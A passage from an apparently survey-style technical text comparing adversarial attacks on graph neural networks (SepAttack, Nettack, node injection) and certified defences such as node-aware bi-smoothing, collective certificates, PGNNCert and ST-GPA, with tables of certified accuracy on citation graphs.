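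For a single target, SepAttack scores each possible word change with the two-factor formula that Zügner and colleagues derived for Nettack. On Cora, each target was a node that the GCN had classified correctly before the attack. With five word changes, SepAttack made the GCN misclassify 23.0% of targets when it edited the target itself and 19.0% when it edited only the target's neighbours, compared with 19.5% and 16.5% for Nettack.

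Since both attacks use the same score, they should choose mostly the same words under equal conditions. SepAttack may lead because it has access to the victim model's own weights, or because it skips Nettack's test of which words can be added. Its speed is a clearer advantage: it takes about 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack.

Across the whole graph, an ordinary 40-step gradient attack did more damage than SepAttack on all four citation graphs. On Cora-ML, it lowered accuracy by 76.2 points, compared with 57.4 for SepAttack. SepAttack's formula finds the largest change in a linear model's scores, but a large change in scores does not always flip the predicted label. The attack in *PEANUT* has the same weakness.

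SepAttack's results also depend heavily on the setup. With the same budget on Cora, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 65.4% in one experiment and to 16.0% in another that used a different training split. It transferred almost perfectly to other architectures on graphs with continuous features, but kept only 20% to 73% of its effect on Cora and Citeseer.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Mafi and colleagues also trained a GCN to give stable predictions when features change along the direction SepAttack chooses. This raised its accuracy on Cora under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3%. They acknowledge that they did not test the defence against an attacker who chooses other directions.

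Such tests matter because a defence may stop only the attacks its designers anticipated. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues showed that many widely cited GNN defences lose most of their apparent robustness when the attacker adapts to them.

The benchmark's ranking of defences has the same limitation. GNNGuard came first on the citation graphs, where the seven attacks made it misclassify an average of 5.5% of targets with one change and 17.6% with five. Most of these attacks used surrogate models without a filter. Ngo and colleagues also ran a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes against the defended model, and report only marginal differences. However, they did not include attacks built to exploit a particular defence's mechanism, such as those that use HAO to get past similarity filters.

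GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is even less meaningful because GNNGuard removed every edge. Changing edges therefore could not affect it, but it also lost any benefit from using them. This removal is surprising because Chen and colleagues had found neighbours' features about as similar on Chameleon as on Cora, so the details of the filter probably matter.

### A checklist for reading an attack result

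1. **Clean error:** How many targets did the model misclassify before the attack? One linear classifier made as many errors without an attack as it did under LiSA.
2. **Random baseline:** How much harm do random changes of the same kind and size do? For poisoning, there should also be a run that retrains the model on the unaltered graph.
3. **Matched budgets:** Did every attack have the same number of nodes and links, and the same freedom to choose their values? LiSA had five fake nodes per target and its rival had one.
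4. **Retrained victim:** Did the model train on the altered graph? Retraining made Metattack much more harmful to a GCN but less harmful to LLaGA.
5. **Adapted attack:** If the model had a defence, did the attacker know about it and try to get around it?
6. **Choice of targets:** How many neighbours did the targets have, and how close were they to the decision boundary? On Cora, three of the strongest attacks in the benchmark, used for evasion, succeeded on 88% of targets with one neighbour but only 18% of those with fifteen.

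## What can be proved about resistance to injected nodes

HAO and CANA got past filters that had stopped earlier attacks. A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has designed yet, so a new attack within that budget can't get past it. The main certificates against injected nodes use randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly thinned copies of the graph. Scholten and colleagues had already applied this method to nodes with rewritten features. An injected node can affect the vote only in copies where some of its links remain.

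### Deleting nodes as well as edges

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presented the first certificate of this kind for general node classification. The attacker may add ρ nodes with any features and up to τ edges each. The defence deletes each edge with probability p_e and each node, together with all its edges, with probability p_n. A deleted target keeps its own features, so the classifier can still label it.

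Earlier smoothing methods deleted only edges. This works badly against injection, because each fake node brings several links and the defence has to remove all of them. Deleting the fake node removes them at once, and deleting a real node removes any fake links attached to it. The probability that no fake link survives is

p̃ = ( p_n + (1 − p_n)(p_e + p_n − p_e·p_n)^τ )^ρ

The table shows what this means for fake nodes with five links each.

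| Event in a random copy | 90% of edges deleted | 90% of edges and 90% of nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A fake node's link to the target survives | 10% | 0.1% |
| One fake node loses all five links | 59.0% | 99.5% |
| Ten fake nodes lose all 50 links | 0.5% | 95.2% |

In the worst case, every copy with a surviving fake link votes for the runner-up. If the leading class and the runner-up get shares p_A and p_B of the votes on the clean graph, the prediction is safe when

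p̃·p_A > p̃·p_B + (1 − p̃)

A lead of just over five percentage points is enough to certify a prediction when p̃ is 95.2%, but even a unanimous vote is not enough when p̃ is 50% or less. At these deletion rates, the certificate can therefore cover at most 141 fake nodes with five links each. The defender estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

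### Certified accuracy and what it costs

The same argument covers poisoning if the defender trains a new model on each copy. Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies for poisoning and 100,000 for evasion, where one model classifies every copy. They also tested a poisoning version in which a model abstains when the target has no links left in its copy. For this version, they assumed that the attacker at most doubles any real node's number of links.

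The next table gives certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and that provably keep their label. Each fake node has up to five links. Bagging, an older method, trains each model on a random sample of nodes and can't use the limit on links.

| Attack and defence | Cora-ML, no fake nodes | 3 | 5 | 10 | Citeseer, no fake nodes | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
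| Evasion, edges deleted | 80.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Evasion, edges and nodes deleted | 73.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 67.4% | 66.6% |
| Poisoning, bagging | 74.4% | 35.4% | 16.3% | 0% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Poisoning, edges and nodes deleted | 77.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 35.1% | 73.4% | 32.1% |
| Poisoning, with abstention | 81.9% | 66.6% | 58.7% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 42.8% |

An ordinary GCN was 81.6% accurate on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer. The evasion certificate therefore lowers accuracy by about eight points on Cora-ML and less than three on Citeseer.

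Its certified accuracy hardly falls as fake nodes are added, probably because the classifier barely uses the links. On Cora-ML, the average number of fake nodes certified is about 101, which is consistent with deletion rates of 90% for both edges and nodes. At those rates, a typical paper loses all its links in about 99% of copies, so the vote depends almost entirely on the paper's own words. Lai and colleagues kept only settings in which the smoothed model was more accurate than a network that ignores links, but the links can't have contributed much to the smoothed model's predictions.

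Under poisoning, the models' votes are more divided and the guarantees are weaker. Abstaining helps because it removes the votes of models whose copy of the graph left the target with no neighbours, but it also leaves few votes. With 90% of nodes and 10% of edges deleted, only about 40 of the 1,000 models vote on a typical Cora-ML paper. At this setting, accuracy was 78.4% without fake nodes, and certified accuracy was 53.3% with 10 fake nodes, 30.0% with 30 and 2.1% with 50. NIPA's smallest budget on the same graph was about 28 fake nodes.

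A weak guarantee does not mean that an attack will succeed. When Lai and colleagues ran an attack with HAO using 50 fake nodes, the model at this setting was still 76.2% accurate. Another setting gave 80.8% accuracy but no guarantee. The attack was not designed to defeat the vote, so a stronger one might do more damage.

### One budget for many targets

This certificate checks each target separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on every one. An attacker who wants to mislabel many nodes has to divide one set of fake nodes among them. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) calculate how many targets' predictions one such set could change at most. Their collective certificate covers only evasion, because it relies on fixed weights to keep a fake node's influence within two steps.

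The certificate uses the same random deletions. A path of i links from a fake node to a target survives with probability ((1 − p_e)(1 − p_n))^i. If p_e is 0.9 and p_n is 0.8, the probability is 2% for a direct link and 0.04% for a path of two links. The certificate counts a target as lost once the chance that at least one fake node reaches it is at least half its lead in the vote. A target with a unanimous vote is therefore lost at 35 direct links, since 1 − 0.98³⁵ is just over 50%.

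The worst attack is then the solution to an optimisation problem:

maximise Σ m_v

subject to w₁ · (direct fake links to v) + w₂ · (two-link fake paths to v) ≥ n_v · m_v

Here m_v is 1 if target v is lost and 0 otherwise, and each fake node can have at most τ links. The weights w₁ and w₂ are −log(1 − 0.02) and −log(1 − 0.0004), or about 0.0202 and 0.0004. The threshold n_v is −log(1 − c_v/2), where c_v is the target's lead. For a unanimous vote, n_v is 0.693.

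The problem is hard to solve because every link is either present or absent, and because a path through two fake nodes exists only if both of its links do. This multiplies two unknowns, x and y. Lai and colleagues replace each product with a new variable q and require

q ≤ x, q ≤ y and q ≥ x + y − 1

When x and y are 0 or 1, these rules force q to equal xy. Letting all the variables take fractional values then turns the task into a linear program that standard software can solve quickly. The program still allows every real attack, but it also allows impossible ones that use half a link. It can therefore overestimate the damage but never underestimate it, so the certificate remains valid.

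The better relaxation first adds up each fake node's links to other fake nodes. With 140 fake nodes and 100 targets, this cuts the extra variables from about two million to 14,000, and the program takes about a minute to solve. The original problem could be solved only for up to 12 fake nodes, and in those cases the relaxation certified about 5% fewer targets than the exact solution.

The table shows the share of targets certified on Citeseer, with up to four links per fake node and the deletion rates above. The targets are 100 randomly chosen papers that the model classified correctly.

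| Fake nodes | Each target separately | Collective, standard relaxation | Collective, better relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0.0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

Lai and colleagues describe the rise from 0.0% to 81.2% as occurring with fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, but this version of Citeseer has 2,110 papers, so the 140 fake nodes equal 6.6%. A rough calculation gives a result similar to the 81.2%. The fake nodes have 560 links in total, enough to give 35 links to each of 16 targets, which would leave 84 out of 100 safe.

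The 81.2% figure leaves out papers that the model misclassifies anyway. If the smoothed model is as accurate as it was in the 2023 tests (67.4%), about 55% of all papers are both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

The collective certificate also guarantees only how many targets are safe, not which ones. An attacker with 140 fake nodes can put 35 links on whichever paper matters most, so the certificate does not protect a specific target such as a fraud victim or a fraudster's own account. It is useful against an attacker like NIPA's, who wants as many errors as possible, although NIPA attacks through poisoning.

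### Certificates designed for poisoning

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, a method that avoids the statistical uncertainty of random copies. It uses a fixed rule to assign each edge to one of several subgraphs, trains a separate model on each subgraph and takes a vote. A fake node with five links can then affect at most five models, whatever its features. The certificate also covers deleted nodes, edge changes and feature changes, but it requires that injected nodes have no training labels. A second version assigns nodes instead of edges, and Li and colleagues report that it does much better against injection than node-aware bi-smoothing.

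Dividing the edges among many models leaves each model with very few. Ten fake nodes with five edges each could change 50 votes, so the defender needs at least 100 models. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when Cora-ML is divided into more than 50 subgraphs, hardly any nodes still have neighbours. On every graph they tested, PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes was lower than the accuracy of a network that ignores edges and is therefore unaffected by such changes.

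The comparison with a network that ignores links matters for injection too, since unlabelled fake nodes can't affect such a network either. In Gosch and colleagues' tests, one was 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML. That is far above bi-smoothing's 55.4% under poisoning, although the network had 843 training labels and the bi-smoothing tests used 350. An operator who wants only a guarantee against ten fake nodes would probably do better to ignore the links.

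Gosch and colleagues' own method, ST-GPA, adds edges to each sparse subgraph. A first model predicts the labels, the method links nodes that seem to share a class, and a second model trains on the result. This makes 800 subgraphs practical on Cora-ML and keeps accuracy above that of the network without links. A similar step adds guessed labels when the attacker can change training labels. ST-GPA covers changed labels and added or deleted edges but not injected nodes, probably in part because a fake node would be present in every subgraph, where the method might link it to real nodes. ST-GPA also relies on homophily, and began to help only when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class.

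How much such a certificate can protect depends on how useful the links are. Without a defence, the GCN in these tests was more accurate than the network without links by 10.6 points on PubMed and 4.8 points on Cora-ML, but 2.9 points less accurate on Citeseer.

An earlier certificate, QPCert, deals directly with the bi-level problem behind Metattack. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) use the fact that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. They replace the inner training problem with a set of equations that describes exactly when the support vector machine's training is complete. A solver then looks for the feature changes that most harm the target's score. If the score still favours the original class, the prediction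 is safe. QPCert covers only changes to existing nodes' features, and it can fail to certify safe predictions because it relaxes part of the problem. The related LabelCert is exact for infinitely wide networks, but it covers only changed labels and works only on graphs with at most 100 to 200 training labels.

### Checking a few accounts to find the rest

Bressan and colleagues try to find fake accounts when the attacker can link them freely to each other but to at most b honest accounts. The defender sees the whole graph and can check whether particular accounts are fake, for example by having staff investigate them. Each check, called a label query, is expensive.

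Their July 2026 algorithm recovers the set of fake accounts with few queries. Its errors, which include both missed fakes and honest accounts wrongly flagged, number at most a fraction γ of the graph. If fakes make up a fixed share of all accounts and the errors may equal a fraction ε of the number of fakes, the algorithm needs roughly b/ε queries, so the number of queries depends mainly on how many honest accounts the attacker reached, not on how many fake ones exist.

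The honest graph must also be well connected. If only a few members of a large honest community had outside contacts, its structure could look just like that of a group of fakes. The theorem therefore requires b to be much smaller than the number of neighbours that any large group of honest accounts has outside the group. The permitted b also shrinks with γ⁶. For errors of up to 10% of the graph, γ⁶ is one millionth, so unless the theorem's unstated constant is large, the guarantee holds only if the attacker reaches fewer than one honest account in a million. The result is theoretical, but it allows unlimited links to each of those b accounts, whereas earlier methods for detecting fake accounts usually limited the number of links.

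### When a recommender creates the links

A certificate for the node classifier does not depend on who creates a link, so it also applies when a recommender suggests a fake account and the user accepts. But it holds only while the numbers of fake accounts and links stay within the certified budget. LiSA's attack on a single target fits a budget of five nodes with five links each, since every fake node has at most four links to other fake nodes and one to the target.

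If a recommender keeps suggesting the same injected accounts to other users, their links could soon exceed that budget. The 102 fake accounts in the Facebook experiment gained about 30 friends each. With 90% of edges and nodes deleted, bi-smoothing can certify robustness against at most 26 injected accounts with that many links. An operator could enforce a budget by having the classifier use only a few links per new account, but would also need to limit the number of new accounts.

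Fake suggestions can also displace real ones, so the target may miss a genuine connection. A certificate that covers only injected nodes does not account for this loss.

The recommender needs its own guarantee because bi-smoothing assumes that a fake node without links is harmless. This is true for the classifier, but a friend recommender can suggest an account that has no links. Lai and colleagues certify a recommender that suggests films, so fake users can never appear among its suggestions. Without fake users, 20.9% of its suggestions matched films that users had rated. With ten fake users who each rated up to ten films, the share guaranteed to match was 1.8%.
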